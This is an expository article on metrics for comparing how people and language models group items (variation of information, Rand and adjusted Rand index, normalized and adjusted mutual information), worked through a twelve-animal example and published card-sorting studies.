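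The classification-error distance is the share of items left unmatched after the best one-to-one pairing of groups. It satisfies symmetry and convex additivity and has the scale 1 − 1/K, but it isn't aligned with the lattice of partitions. For example, putting the bat in its own group counts as one error in twelve, the same as putting it with the birds.

*Metric-Entropy Pairs on Lattices* (Simovici, 2007) shows that many distances align with the lattice. If η is any function that scores a single partition, the distance 2η(R) − η(A) − η(B) between A and B satisfies the first three axioms. It also satisfies the triangle inequality if η is submodular and never falls as a partition gets finer. Choosing entropy for η gives VI, and choosing one minus the sum of the squared group shares gives the Mirkin metric. Both choices of η belong to a continuous family of generalized entropies, and Baez and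 colleagues obtain essentially the same family by changing how their coin's odds are weighted. Convex additivity is therefore the axiom that separates VI from the other distances this family produces.

The choice matters a lot for the animals. The last row of this table is for an unrelated sorting into four groups, each with one furry animal, one bird and one sea animal. Lower scores mean closer agreement with the people.

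| Sorting | VI in bits | Mirkin | Van Dongen | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Model L | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Model X | 1.623 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Everything in one group | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Every animal alone | 2.000 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Unrelated sorting | 3.585 | 0.417 | 0.708 | 0.750 |

Each of the three models is closest to the people on at least one distance: Model L by VI and van Dongen's metric, Model S by the Mirkin metric, and Model X by classification error. The Mirkin metric also gives Model X the same score as "every animal alone". It puts the unrelated sorting closer to the people than a single group is, and Wagner and Wagner repeat van Dongen's complaint about this kind of result. Classification error gives the unrelated sorting the same score as "every animal alone".

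These conflicts arise because the partitions are far apart. Meilă (2011), in *Local equivalences of distances between clusterings*, proved that when either the classification error or the pair-based distance between two partitions is small, the other must be small too, within limits that depend on the group sizes. Partitions from people and language models are rarely that close.

### Do the axioms suit categories?

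Meilă doubts that any single measure is best and recommends choosing one to fit the task, so we need to check the axioms against what people want from shared categories.

VI's symmetry is less suitable when people will write instructions in their own categories and a system will carry them out using the model's. An instruction to feed the birds would work with Model S's groups but not with Model L's. VI still rates Model L as closer to the people's categories, because Model L's merger affects eight animals and Model S's splits affect all twelve. Reading the two halves of VI separately avoids this problem.

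Additivity under refinement suits categories that nest, such as animals, birds and songbirds, because the distances between successive levels add up to the distance from the broadest to the narrowest, whichever levels come between. But the axiom does not restrict which members of a group stay together when the group is split. Model S would still be one bit from the people's grouping if it paired the robin with the penguin and the finch with the eagle.

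Under additivity through the common refinement, splitting an item off is a smaller error than moving it to a wrong group. Splitting the bat off from the furry animals gives a distance of 0.270 bits, and moving it to the birds gives 0.571. Meilă defends this with image segmentation, where breaking a patch of pixels off an object is a smaller mistake than attaching it to another object. The argument also works well for categories, since a model with a separate group for the bat can still leave it out when told to feed the birds, but a model that has grouped it with the birds will feed it. Meilă adds that the axiom is wrong for tasks where two partitions should count as close only if they have similar numbers of groups. Designing a website menu might be such a task, because doubling the number of headings makes a different menu even if every heading is sensible.

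Convex additivity makes the distance local. Splitting the birds into two pairs adds a third of a bit to the distance, however the fish are divided, as long as both partitions divide them the same way. This helps with diagnosis, because a researcher can trace the total back to particular categories. The adjusted Rand index doesn't have this property. The drawback is that each category is weighted by its number of items, so a small category has little effect on the score, however important it is.

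The logarithmic scale is the hardest to judge. With the bounded scale 1 − 1/K, going from 10 equal groups to 100 raises the distance from a single group only from 0.90 to 0.99. With VI, the distance doubles from 3.32 to 6.64 bits. This is useful because people use thousands of categories, and the scale should still separate fine partitions. For coarse partitions, the logarithmic scale is a disadvantage. In lecture slides, Meilă warns that VI "grows fast for small K" and recommends classification error when there are few groups.

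### When a model that does not sort at all scores better

VI's worst result in the table above is that a model with all twelve animals in one group is closer to people (1.585 bits) than Model X is (1.623 bits). The one-group model doesn't distinguish between the animals at all, while Model X has three categories and places nine of the twelve animals correctly.

The reason is that VI counts both the information missing from a model's groups and the information in them that is unrelated to the human partition. The single group lacks all 1.585 bits of the human partition but adds no unrelated information. Model X's groups lack only 0.811 bits but add 0.811 unrelated bits. Counting both is coherent and would make sense if the aim were to store or transmit the two partitions. But it is a poor guide to whether a model has learned human categories, because Model X's groups contain about half of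 the information in the human partition and the single group contains none.

The problem is most severe when there are few categories. Suppose people divide 200 requests into 100 that a chatbot should answer and 100 that it should refuse. A model that puts 12 of each in the wrong group agrees with people on 88% of the requests, but its VI is 1.059 bits. A model that puts all requests in one group scores better, with a VI of exactly 1 bit. With ten equal categories and errors spread evenly over the wrong groups, a model can misplace about 26% of the items before it scores worse than a single group.

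Any formula that satisfies all five axioms has this fault, because the axioms fix both of the scores being compared. The other distances in the table rank Model X ahead of the single group, but the Mirkin metric gives Model X the same score as "every animal alone", and van Dongen's gives it the same score as Model S. A researcher who uses VI should therefore also report H(A), which is the score of a model that puts every animal in one group. A VI above H(A) is a warning sign, and the two conditional entropies then show whether the model's groups contain any information about the human ones.

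### Comparing values across tasks

In 2007, Meilă paid particular attention to whether values from different experiments are comparable, a question earlier work had rarely discussed. VI depends on the proportions in which groups overlap, not on the number of items, so 12 animals and 12,000 give the same value if those proportions are the same. Wagner and Wagner therefore conclude that distances from different datasets are on the same scale as long as the number of groups stays within a common limit.

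The number of categories is a bigger obstacle to interpreting VI. A VI of one bit always means that translating between the two partitions takes an average of one bit per item, counting both directions, but whether that is a large disagreement depends on how much information the human partition contains. A model that puts every item in one category scores one bit against two equal human categories and 5 bits against 32, so in the second case a model that scores one bit has reproduced most of the human partition.

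The upper limit on VI differs across the three psychology datasets used by Shani and colleagues. It is 6.64 bits for the dataset with 10 categories and 8.34 bits for the one with 18. For the dataset with 8 categories, 2 log₂ K would be 6 bits, but there are only 48 items, so the limit is log₂ 48 = 5.58 bits. If the three VI values were averaged, the dataset with the most categories could affect the result most.

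Dividing each value by its limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because the values for random groupings aren't a fixed fraction of the limit. Nguyen and colleagues observe in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* that information-based measures have no constant baseline, and that their average under random grouping varies most when there are few items per group. VI is therefore safest for comparing several models on the same items against the same human partition, where H(A) and the number of items are fixed.

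## The Rand index and its adjustment for chance

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) averages zero for random groupings, which gives a reference point for judging whether a model did better than chance. Variation of information has no fixed value for random groupings, so its score alone doesn't show this. The ARI also works without shared category names because it compares pairs of items instead of groups. For every pair, the people and the model each put the two items either together or apart.

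### Counting pairs

A group of k animals contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the twelve animals make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and the people's three groups of four contain 18 of them. Model S's groups contain only 6 pairs, all of which are also together in the people's sorting. Applying the same formula to each cell of the overlap table and adding the results gives the number of pairs that are together in both sortings, and subtraction gives the other counts.

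| Sorting | Together in both | Together for people only | Together for model only | Apart in both | Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 6 | 12 | 0 | 48 | 0.818 |
| Model L | 18 | 0 | 16 | 32 | 0.758 |
| Model X | 9 | 9 | 9 | 39 | 0.727 |
| Everything in one group | 18 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Every animal alone | 0 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 0.727 |
| Unrelated sorting | 0 | 18 | 12 | 36 | 0.545 |

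The Rand index, which Rand proposed in 1971, is the share of pairs on which the two sortings agree. For Model S it is (6 + 48)/66 = 0.818.

Most of that agreement is easy to achieve. Of Model S's 54 agreements with people, 48 are pairs that both keep apart, such as the dog and the tuna. A model that puts every animal in its own category agrees with people on the same 48 pairs and scores 0.727, the same as Model X.

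The Rand index expected by chance rises with the number of groups. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, approximate it for two random sortings of many items into K groups each as 1/K² + (1 − 1/K)², which is 0.56 for 3 groups, 0.82 for 10 and 0.94 for 34. A Rand index of 0.94 could therefore reflect close agreement or, with 34 groups, no more agreement than chance. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, conclude that the index will usually fall between 0.70 and 1.00. Meilă says researchers mostly use the adjusted form mainly because the Rand index behaves oddly as the number of groups grows.

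### Subtracting what chance would give

The standard way to correct any agreement score for chance is

adjusted score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected).

The adjustment rescales the Rand index so that a score equal to the chance average becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in the same way, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is kappa calculated on pairs of items, with "together" and "apart" as the two categories.

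The expected value depends on how random groupings are defined. The standard version, from 1985, keeps the sizes of all the groups and shuffles the items among them. Model S has six groups of two animals, so each shuffle puts 6 of the 66 pairs together, and every pair is equally likely to be among them. The people put 18 pairs together, so the expected number of pairs that both the people and the shuffled grouping put together is 18 × 6/66 = 1.636.

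The formula takes the maximum to be the average of the two totals, (18 + 6)/2 = 12. Model S actually shares 6 pairs with the people, so

ARI = (6 − 1.636) / (12 − 1.636) = 4.364 / 10.364 = 0.421.

In general, let P be the number of pairs together in A, Q the number together in B, T the number together in both and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N).

Model L shares 18 pairs with the people, where 9.273 are expected by chance and the maximum is 26, so its adjusted Rand index is 0.522. Model X shares 9, where 4.909 are expected and the maximum is 18, so its adjusted index is 0.3125. Applying the adjustment to the Rand index itself gives the same results. For Model S, the expected Rand index is 0.686, and (0.818 − 0.686)/(1 − 0.686) is again 0.421.

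Both extreme partitions now score zero. "Everything in one group" shares 18 pairs with the people, which is the number expected by chance because shuffling the animals within a single group changes nothing. "Every animal alone" shares no pairs, which is also what chance would produce. The unrelated sorting scores −0.279 because it agrees with people less than expected by chance. The lowest possible score varies with the partitions, and Chacón and Rastrojo (2022) derived an explicit formula for it in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*.

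Model S puts only 6 pairs together, so it can't reach the maximum of 12 shared pairs. It shares as many pairs with people as its group sizes allow, but it scores only 0.421 because the ARI penalizes a difference in granularity. GPT-4o averaged 0.42 in the card-sorting studies by Kuric and colleagues, and that average alone doesn't show whether it often joined cards that people kept apart or never did.

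The ARI also depends on the number of items, even when the proportions in the overlap table stay the same. If the set contains two of each of the twelve animals, and both sides sort them as before, Model X's ARI rises from 0.3125 to 0.384. As the number of each animal grows, the ARI approaches 0.4375. A difference of 0.1 between a small study and a large one may therefore come entirely from the number of items.

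The penalty for splitting one category also depends on the other categories, a property that Meilă criticizes in all adjusted indices. Splitting the birds into two pairs lowers a model's ARI by 0.164 if its categories otherwise match the people's exactly, but by 0.224 if it has already split the other two groups. Variation of information rises by the same amount in both cases.

### What counts as a random sorting

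Shuffling items while keeping group sizes fixed suits a task that sets those sizes, such as sorting items into six pairs. A language model that receives only a list and a request for groups chooses how many groups to make and how large they are. *K*-means doesn't fix the sizes either. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) calls fixed sizes a strong assumption that all cluster studies violate. According to *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, researchers often use this shuffle to adjust for chance for historical and analytic reasons.

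Gates and Ahn work out two alternatives. One fixes only the number of groups and treats every partition with that many groups as equally likely, which suits k-means because the researcher sets K. The other treats every partition of the items as equally likely. When one partition is the reference, they recommend holding it fixed and randomizing only the other.

Both alternatives use the chance that a random partition puts a given pair of animals in the same group. Treating the pair as one item leaves eleven items, which can be partitioned in 678,570 ways. Twelve animals can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways, so the chance is 16%. For partitions into exactly three groups, the same method gives 28,501 out of 86,526, or 33%. The table shows how the adjusted scores change with the human partition held fixed.

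| Sorting | Group sizes fixed (usual ARI) | Number of groups fixed | All partitions equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| Model L | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.299 |
| Model X | 0.3125 | 0.354 | 0.212 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 | −1.102 |
| Every animal alone | 0 | 0 | 0.212 |

In the last column, Model S overtakes Model L, and "every animal alone" ties with Model X again, because the correction is the same for every model and so leaves the Rand index's ranking unchanged. This makes the correction a poor choice for comparing models with different granularities.

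A more serious alternative to the usual ARI fixes only the number of groups. Gates and Ahn ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with K set to 10, and almost every run produced a different set of group sizes. Switching between the two corrections changed the rank of most runs. They also applied hierarchical clustering to data from 35 studies of gene expression in cancer. In seven of these, the result was better than chance by the usual ARI but worse than chance with only the number of groups fixed.

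However, the zero point of the usual ARI is correct even when the group sizes are not fixed. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2021) prove in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* that if a measure has the same average for random groupings of every possible set of sizes, it also has that average when the sizes vary. If a model chose its group sizes by any method and then assigned the animals to groups at random, its expected ARI would still be zero.

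Fixing only the number of groups doesn't have this property. With that correction, randomly dealing the animals into three groups of four scores 0.061 on average, while randomly dealing them into groups of ten, one and one scores −0.379. Neither method uses any information about the animals, so the difference comes only from the group sizes. A similar effect may explain the results of the seven cancer studies. When comparing categories, it is clearer to use the usual ARI and report the group sizes separately.

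Random groupings have an average adjusted Rand index (ARI) of zero, but their scores vary more for some sets of cluster sizes than for others. A researcher who keeps the best of many results will therefore favour the sizes whose scores vary most. Klede, Altstidl and colleagues (2023) call this type II bias in *p-value Adjustment for Monotonous, Unbiased, and Fast Clustering Comparison* and propose a version of the Rand index based on p-values to remove it. The bias matters when someone tries every layer of a language model and reports the highest ARI.

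### Large categories dominate

Doubling the size of a group roughly quadruples its number of pairs, so large categories have far more influence on the ARI than small ones. Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with 56 items in two groups of 20 and two groups of 8. The small groups contain 29% of the items but only 13% of the pairs that share a group. The ARI is 0.90 when two partitions agree perfectly on the large groups and completely mix up the small ones, but 0.36 when the reverse is true.

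The adjusted Rand index (ARI) can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose people sort 1,000 requests to a chatbot into 480 about coding, 480 about writing and 40 about building weapons. One model has no weapons category and divides those 40 requests evenly between coding and writing. Its ARI is 0.92. Another model reproduces the weapons category exactly but swaps 20 coding requests with 20 writing requests. Its ARI is only 0.85, although it also misplaces 40 requests. The weapons category holds 4% of the requests but only 0.3% of the pairs that people put together, so losing it has little effect on the ARI.

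It is sometimes appropriate to give large groups the extra weight. Gösgens and colleagues give the example of a system that groups a user's photos by person and lists the largest groups first, so the user would rarely notice a mistake in a small group.

Where small categories matter, Warrens and van der Hoef recommend a separate adjusted score for each group. For human group i, it is

(wᵢ − q) / (1 − q),

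where wᵢ is the share of the group's pairs that the model also puts together, and q is the share of all pairs that the model puts together. For the model without a weapons category, the coding and writing groups each score 1 and the weapons group scores −0.02, which is no better than chance. The ARI is a weighted average of such scores for the groups of both partitions. Each group's weight is its number of pairs multiplied by the number of pairs that the other partition keeps apart, so large groups count most. Warrens and van der Hoef suggest ordinary averages as an alternative when group sizes differ a lot. The ordinary average over the three human groups is 0.66, a much clearer warning than 0.92.

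### When more disagreement raises the score

Gösgens and colleagues found that the ARI can rise when one kind of disagreement increases and nothing else changes. Suppose one pair is together in both sortings, two are together only for people, one is together only for the model, and none are apart in both. The ARI is then −0.50. If the number of pairs together only for people increases from two to three and the other counts stay the same, the ARI rises to −0.43. No set of items has exactly four or five pairs, so these counts illustrate the formula but could not come from a real sorting.

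The flaw is unlikely to matter much in practice because it appears only when the ARI is below zero and the comparison is between different sets of items. For a fixed set, the total number of pairs is constant, so each new disagreement replaces an agreement. Gösgens and colleagues prove that the ARI then falls, unless the human partition is one of the two extremes.

### The correlation between pairs

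A close relative of the ARI avoids this flaw. Write each sorting as a list of 66 numbers, with 1 for every pair that is together and 0 for every pair that is apart, and calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists. With the same letters as before, the pair correlation is

(NT − PQ) / √(P(N − P) Q(N − Q)).

Random groupings again score zero on average. Model L scores 0.594, Model S 0.516 and Model X 0.3125, the same order as with the ARI.

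Warrens and van der Hoef show that the ARI and the pair correlation are both averages of the same two one-way scores, each adjusted for chance. The first score measures how far the model keeps together the pairs that people put together, and the second measures how far people keep together the pairs that the model puts together. Model S scores 0.267 on the first and 1 on the second, while Model L scores 1 and 0.353. The ARI is the harmonic mean of the two scores, and the pair correlation is their geometric mean. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so the pair correlation is higher than the ARI when one partition is much finer than the other. Model X puts as many pairs together as people do, so its one-way scores are equal, and its ARI and pair correlation are the same.

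The pair correlation has a fixed lower limit of −1. Gösgens and colleagues convert it into a true distance by taking its arccosine, but the average distance for random groupings is then only approximately constant. If a model puts all items in one group or each item in its own group, the formula gives 0/0, because correlation is undefined when all the values in a list are identical. Software may return an error in these cases, whereas the ARI is zero.

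## Mutual-information scores and their adjustment for chance

Mutual information on its own doesn't penalize a model for dividing items too finely, and its maximum depends on how many categories there are. Researchers who compare language models with people therefore usually divide it by some measure of the entropy in the two partitions, which gives the normalized mutual information, or NMI:

NMI = I(A;B) / D.

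### Five denominators

Researchers use at least five versions of D. Four combine the entropies H(A) and H(B) by taking their minimum, geometric mean, ordinary mean or maximum. The fifth is the joint entropy H(A,B), the number of bits needed to name an item's group in both partitions, which is also the entropy of the common refinement. With any of the five, the score is 1 for identical partitions and 0 for partitions that share no information, as long as D isn't zero.

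| Denominator | Model S | Model L | Model X | Every animal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| Geometric mean | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.488 | 0.665 |
| Mean | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.488 | 0.613 |
| Maximum | 0.613 | 0.579 | 0.488 | 0.442 |
| Joint entropy | 0.613 | 0.579 | 0.323 | 0.442 |

For Model S, the mutual information is 1.585 bits, and the two entropies are 1.585 and 2.585 bits. The mean of the entropies is 2.085 bits, so the NMI is 1.585/2.085 = 0.760. Model X has the same entropy as the people's partition, so the first four denominators are equal, and only dividing by the joint entropy gives it a different score.

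With the minimum as the denominator, a model scores a perfect 1 if its partition refines the human one or vice versa. Even a model that puts every animal in its own category scores 1, so the minimum is a poor choice for a general score. It would make sense if differences in granularity didn't matter at all.

Subtracting NMI from 1 gives a measure of difference, but only two of the five versions are true distances, or metrics. In a longer 2010 paper, Nguyen and colleagues examined which versions are metrics and recommended 1 − I/max(H(A), H(B)), which they call the normalized information distance. The other metric is the version normalized by the joint entropy, which equals the variation of information (VI) divided by H(A,B).

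The version with the ordinary mean violates the triangle inequality in the twelve-animal example. The unrelated sorting, whose four groups each contain one furry animal, one bird and one sea animal, shares no information with the people's partition, so the distance between them is 1. But "every animal alone" is 0.387 from the people's partition and 0.284 from the unrelated sorting, so the path through it has a length of only 0.671. With the maximum or the joint entropy in place of the mean, the same path has a length of exactly 1.

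This matters for mapping many models or grouping them by similarity, because both tasks use the distances between models. It matters much less for ranking models against one human partition. Nguyen and colleagues also prefer the maximum because it makes better use of the range from 0 to 1. The joint entropy is never smaller than the larger of the two entropies, so normalizing by it instead can only lower scores, as it does for Model X.

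### Random groupings score above zero

With the mean as the denominator, "every animal alone" gets an NMI of 0.613, well above Model X's 0.488, so a model that groups no animals together scores higher than one that places nine of the twelve correctly. Using the maximum or the joint entropy as the denominator lowers the 0.613 to 0.442, but with the joint entropy "every animal alone" still scores higher than Model X.

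The larger denominator only partly offsets the advantage of having many small groups, which can look informative by chance. Two of the twelve animals drawn at random have a 3 in 11 chance of coming from the same human group. Even if they don't, knowing that an animal belongs to that pair narrows its human group from three possibilities to two.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect in 2009 by assigning items to groups at random and comparing the results with a fixed "true" grouping. For each number of groups, they averaged the scores of 10,000 random groupings, using sets of 30 to 2,000 items. Average NMI rose steadily with the number of groups, most visibly when there were few items per group. They point out that a random grouping with seven groups would tend to score higher than a random one with three, although neither used any information about the items. The adjusted Rand index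 (ARI) stayed close to zero throughout.

The effect is a particular problem for comparisons with people because human sorting studies rarely have more than a few dozen items. It may also explain some disagreements between NMI and other scores. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports the V-measure, which is NMI with the mean as its denominator, for groups of associated words. Claude 3.5 Haiku often had a high V-measure without the highest ARI. A finer partition would produce this pattern, but so would several other differences.

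### Subtracting the expected mutual information

The adjusted mutual information, or AMI, applies the same correction for chance as the ARI, with the same shuffling of items among groups of fixed sizes:

AMI = (I(A;B) − E) / (D − E),

where E is the expected mutual information and D is one of the denominators above.

Nguyen and colleagues derived an exact formula for E in their 2009 paper. At first sight this would require going through every overlap table that shuffling can produce, but mutual information is a sum over cells, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each cell can therefore be treated separately. Let n be the number of items, aᵢ the size of human group i, and bⱼ the size of model group j. If the cell contains k items, it contributes

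(k/n) log₂ (nk / aᵢbⱼ)

to the mutual information, or nothing if k is zero. The probability of getting k items is hypergeometric, like the probability of drawing k red balls from an urn without putting any back:

P(k) = C(aᵢ, k) × C(n − aᵢ, bⱼ − k) / C(n, bⱼ).

C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. E is the sum of each contribution times its probability, taken over all values of k and all cells.

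Model S is an easy example because all its cells are alike. One cell compares the people's group of four birds with one of the model's pairs. There are 66 ways to choose a pair from twelve animals.

| Birds in the pair | Ways | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | (1/12) log₂ (12/8) = 0.049 |
| 2 | 6 | (2/12) log₂ (24/8) = 0.264 |

The average contribution is (32 × 0.049 + 6 × 0.264)/66, or 0.0476 bits. There are 3 × 6 = 18 such cells, which makes E = 0.858 bits before rounding the steps. A random division of the animals into pairs thus gives more than half of the 1.585 bits that Model S gets. With the mean as the denominator,

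AMI = (1.585 − 0.858) / (2.085 − 0.858) = 0.593.

With the maximum it is 0.727/1.727 = 0.421. (This happens to equal Model S's ARI, but the two scores usually differ.)

| Sorting | Mutual information | Expected by chance | NMI, mean | AMI, mean | AMI, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 1.585 | 0.858 | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.421 |
| Model L | 0.918 | 0.159 | 0.734 | 0.695 | 0.532 |
| Model X | 0.774 | 0.337 | 0.488 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
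| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every animal alone | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.613 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated sorting | 0 | 0.523 | 0 | −0.412 | −0.354 |

As with the ARI, both extreme partitions score zero and the unrelated sorting falls below zero.

With the mean as its denominator, AMI equals one minus the ratio of the observed VI to the average VI after shuffling. Model S is 1 bit from the people and shuffled versions of it average 2.455 bits, so its AMI is 1 − 1/2.455 = 0.593. AMI corrects the worst fault of VI, which places "everything in one group" closer to the people than Model X. Model X has an AMI of 0.350 and the single group has zero. Unlike VI, however, one minus the AMI is not a metric.

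### Why the correction puts Model L ahead of Model S

NMI ranks Model S slightly above Model L, and AMI reverses the order. Model L has only two large groups, and shuffling animals between them gives 0.159 bits of mutual information on average, so the correction lowers its score only a little. The correction lowers Model S's score much more, because its pairs would have been fairly informative whichever animals were in them.

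Model S's agreement with people is the least likely of the three to arise by chance, even though its AMI is below Model L's. All six of Model S's pairs lie inside human groups, which happens in only 1 of 385 random pairings. Model L keeps every human group whole, which happens in 1 of 165 shuffles. For Model X, 1 shuffle in 25 gives at least as much mutual information as the model does.

This is because AMI measures how much of the distance from the chance average to a perfect score a model has covered. Model S's categories provide as much information about the human groups as possible, but its extra divisions raise D, and the high chance average reduces its gain over chance. For someone who regards those divisions as harmless, its AMI of 0.593 isn't a sign of weak agreement.

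Standardized mutual information expresses the distance from chance in standard deviations. It divides I(A;B) − E by the standard deviation of the mutual information across shuffles. Bailey's *Statistically Correcting for Chance using the Adjusted and Standardized Mutual Information Measures* presents it alongside AMI. Model L scores 5.08, Model S 3.79 and Model X 2.05. The order still doesn't match the probabilities above, because the results of shuffling so few animals are far from a bell curve. With small sets of items, it is safer to count the shuffles that have at least as much mutual information as the model.

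Markelius and colleagues took a similar approach to their interview themes, shuffling the model's labels 100,000 times and recalculating the AMI each time. The formula guarantees that the shuffled scores centre on zero, so the shuffling was useful for showing how widely they spread. The observed values, 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes, were well above the shuffled scores.

A permutation test can rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the agreement is strong. As the number of items grows, the scores from shuffled labels move closer to zero, so even a very low AMI can be almost impossible to get by chance. The AMI itself is a better guide to how much two partitions have in common.

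### Check the denominator

Papers and software packages use different denominators, often without saying which. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, `sklearn.metrics.adjusted_mutual_info_score` uses the mean by default, but the current documentation notes that the default was the maximum before version 0.22. The same code could therefore have given Model S a score of 0.421 before an upgrade and 0.593 after it. An older scikit-learn page shows that the library warned users about the coming change, but someone reading a published paper would not see that warning.

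Markelius and colleagues print the formula with the maximum of the two entropies in the denominator, but they calculated their scores with scikit-learn, which currently uses the mean by default. Unless they changed that setting, their score of 0.231 doesn't come from the printed formula, which would give the same value or a lower one. The difference is probably small for the themes, since each side had five and the two entropies are unlikely to be far apart. It would be large for partitions that differ as much in granularity as Model S's and the people's.

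Comparing AMI with NMI can catch some other errors. When the two use the same denominator, a positive AMI can't be higher than the NMI, because subtracting chance agreement can only lower an imperfect score. In the appendix by Shani and colleagues, BERT-large has an NMI of 0.165 and an AMI of 0.273 on Rosch's 1975 categories. Different denominators could in principle produce this gap, but the gap and the column's negative values together suggest that the column contains some other quantity.

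### How much of a card-sorting score is chance

The card-sorting study by Kuric and colleagues is a good test of how much the correction matters because it reports both NMI and ARI for the same comparisons. It covers 28 studies that professionals had run for their own work, on subjects from healthcare to device settings. These used 10 to 87 cards, with a median of 34, and most participants were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

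The researchers asked GPT-4o to simulate individual participants, to give one set of categories for the whole sample, and to estimate the percentage of participants who would put each pair of cards together. The table shows the average agreement with the human partitions and the average number of changes needed to turn one partition into the other.

| Request to GPT-4o | NMI | ARI | Changes needed |
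|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate each participant | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19.0 |
| Estimate the percentage for each pair | 0.68 | 0.39 | 12.0 |
| Give one set of categories | 0.68 | 0.42 | 11.3 |

Telling the model about the participants and their instructions made no real difference. Asking for one set of categories without that context gave an NMI of 0.69 and the same ARI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on that request, with an NMI of 0.73.

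Kuric and colleagues use NMI as their primary measure because it can compare partitions with different numbers of groups. In the abstract they report that the mutual-information scores show "a good degree of agreement", but in the results section they call the agreement moderate. NMI needs a correction for chance when the numbers of groups differ. The simulated participants produced a median of ten pooled groups, against eight for the real ones, and the extra groups would have raised their NMI even if the model had sorted the cards at random.

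Suppose 40 cards are in eight equal groups in one partition and ten equal groups in the other. The formula above gives an expected mutual information of 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the mean of the two entropies is 2.19 nats, so two unrelated partitions of this kind would have an NMI of about 0.41 by chance. This example is only illustrative, because the study's own baseline depends on the group sizes in each of the 28 studies, and those data are confidential. Unequal groups would usually lower the figure, and fewer than 40 cards would raise it.

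If 0.41 is roughly right, most of the simulated participants' NMI of 0.50 would be due to chance, and their AMI would be only about 0.15. For the direct request, where both sides had a median of eight groups, the same calculation gives a chance level of 0.36 and reduces an NMI of 0.68 to an AMI of about 0.50. The corrected values are much closer to the ARI. Simulating participants scores about three-quarters as high as asking for one set of categories when measured by NMI, but less than a third as high after the correction.

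Chance could also affect the study's finding that agreement falls as the number of cards rises. For the direct request, the average NMI was 0.77 in studies with up to 26 cards, 0.70 in those with 27 to 45 and 0.65 in larger ones. If people and the model always made eight equal groups, the NMI expected by chance would be 0.53 with 24 cards and 0.36 with 40. NMIs of 0.77 and 0.70 would then correspond to AMIs of 0.51 and 0.53, so the decline between the small and medium studies would disappear.

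But people probably make more groups when they have more cards, which could keep the chance level almost constant. It is 0.33 for 20 cards in five groups on each side and 0.34 for 60 cards in ten. The published averages don't show which explanation is right. Kuric and colleagues could easily find out by calculating AMI, which is also available in scikit-learn, the library they used for their scores.

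The models in the study date from February 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a replication with current ones. Markelius and colleagues used a newer model, but they compared it with a single human analyst on a much more interpretive task, so their AMI of 0.231 doesn't show whether models have become better or worse at sorting cards. Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same cards and reporting AMI, its denominator and the group sizes.

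## Choosing a measure by its properties and by what it predicts

Variation of information (VI) is a true distance, but it places a model that puts all the animals in one group closer to people than Model X is. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoid this fault, but neither is a distance. To make such trade-offs explicit, Gösgens and colleagues listed the properties a measure might need and worked out which measures have each property. Their list differs from Meilă's axioms, which concern how distances add up and don't cover random groupings.

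### What each property requires

Maximal agreement means that identical partitions get the best possible score and no others do. Symmetry means that swapping the human and model partitions does not change the score. All the measures in the table below have both properties, but they differ on the other four.

| Measure | Distance | Linear running time | Monotonicity | Constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
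| VI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NMI, mean | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NMI, maximum | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BCubed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ARI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pair correlation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approximately |

The distance property requires a measure to satisfy the triangle inequality, if necessary after reversing the scale so that zero means agreement. This is useful when the human partition is an estimate. If a pooled partition from 50 people is within 0.2 bits of the one that thousands of people would produce, a model's VI from the first can't differ from its VI from the second by more than 0.2 bits.

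A measure with linear running time takes time proportional to the number of items. AMI takes longer, especially for large datasets with many small groups. *FastAMI* (2023) estimates it by random sampling. The difference in running time rarely matters for human sorting studies, which are small.

Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever a change to a model's partition removes disagreements with people and creates no new ones. Gösgens and colleagues show that every such change can be broken down into steps of two kinds. One kind splits a model group without separating any items that people put together, as when Model L's large group is split into furry animals and birds. The other merges two model groups that lie inside the same human group, as when Model S's two pairs of birds become one group.

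Monotonicity is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because it doesn't require the score to rise when a change that improves the grouping also creates a new disagreement. For example, most people would call it an improvement if Model X moved the bat back to the group with the dog, the horse and the mouse. But the dolphin is still in that group, so the move would create a new disagreement about the bat and the dolphin. Two monotone measures can therefore rank many pairs of models differently.

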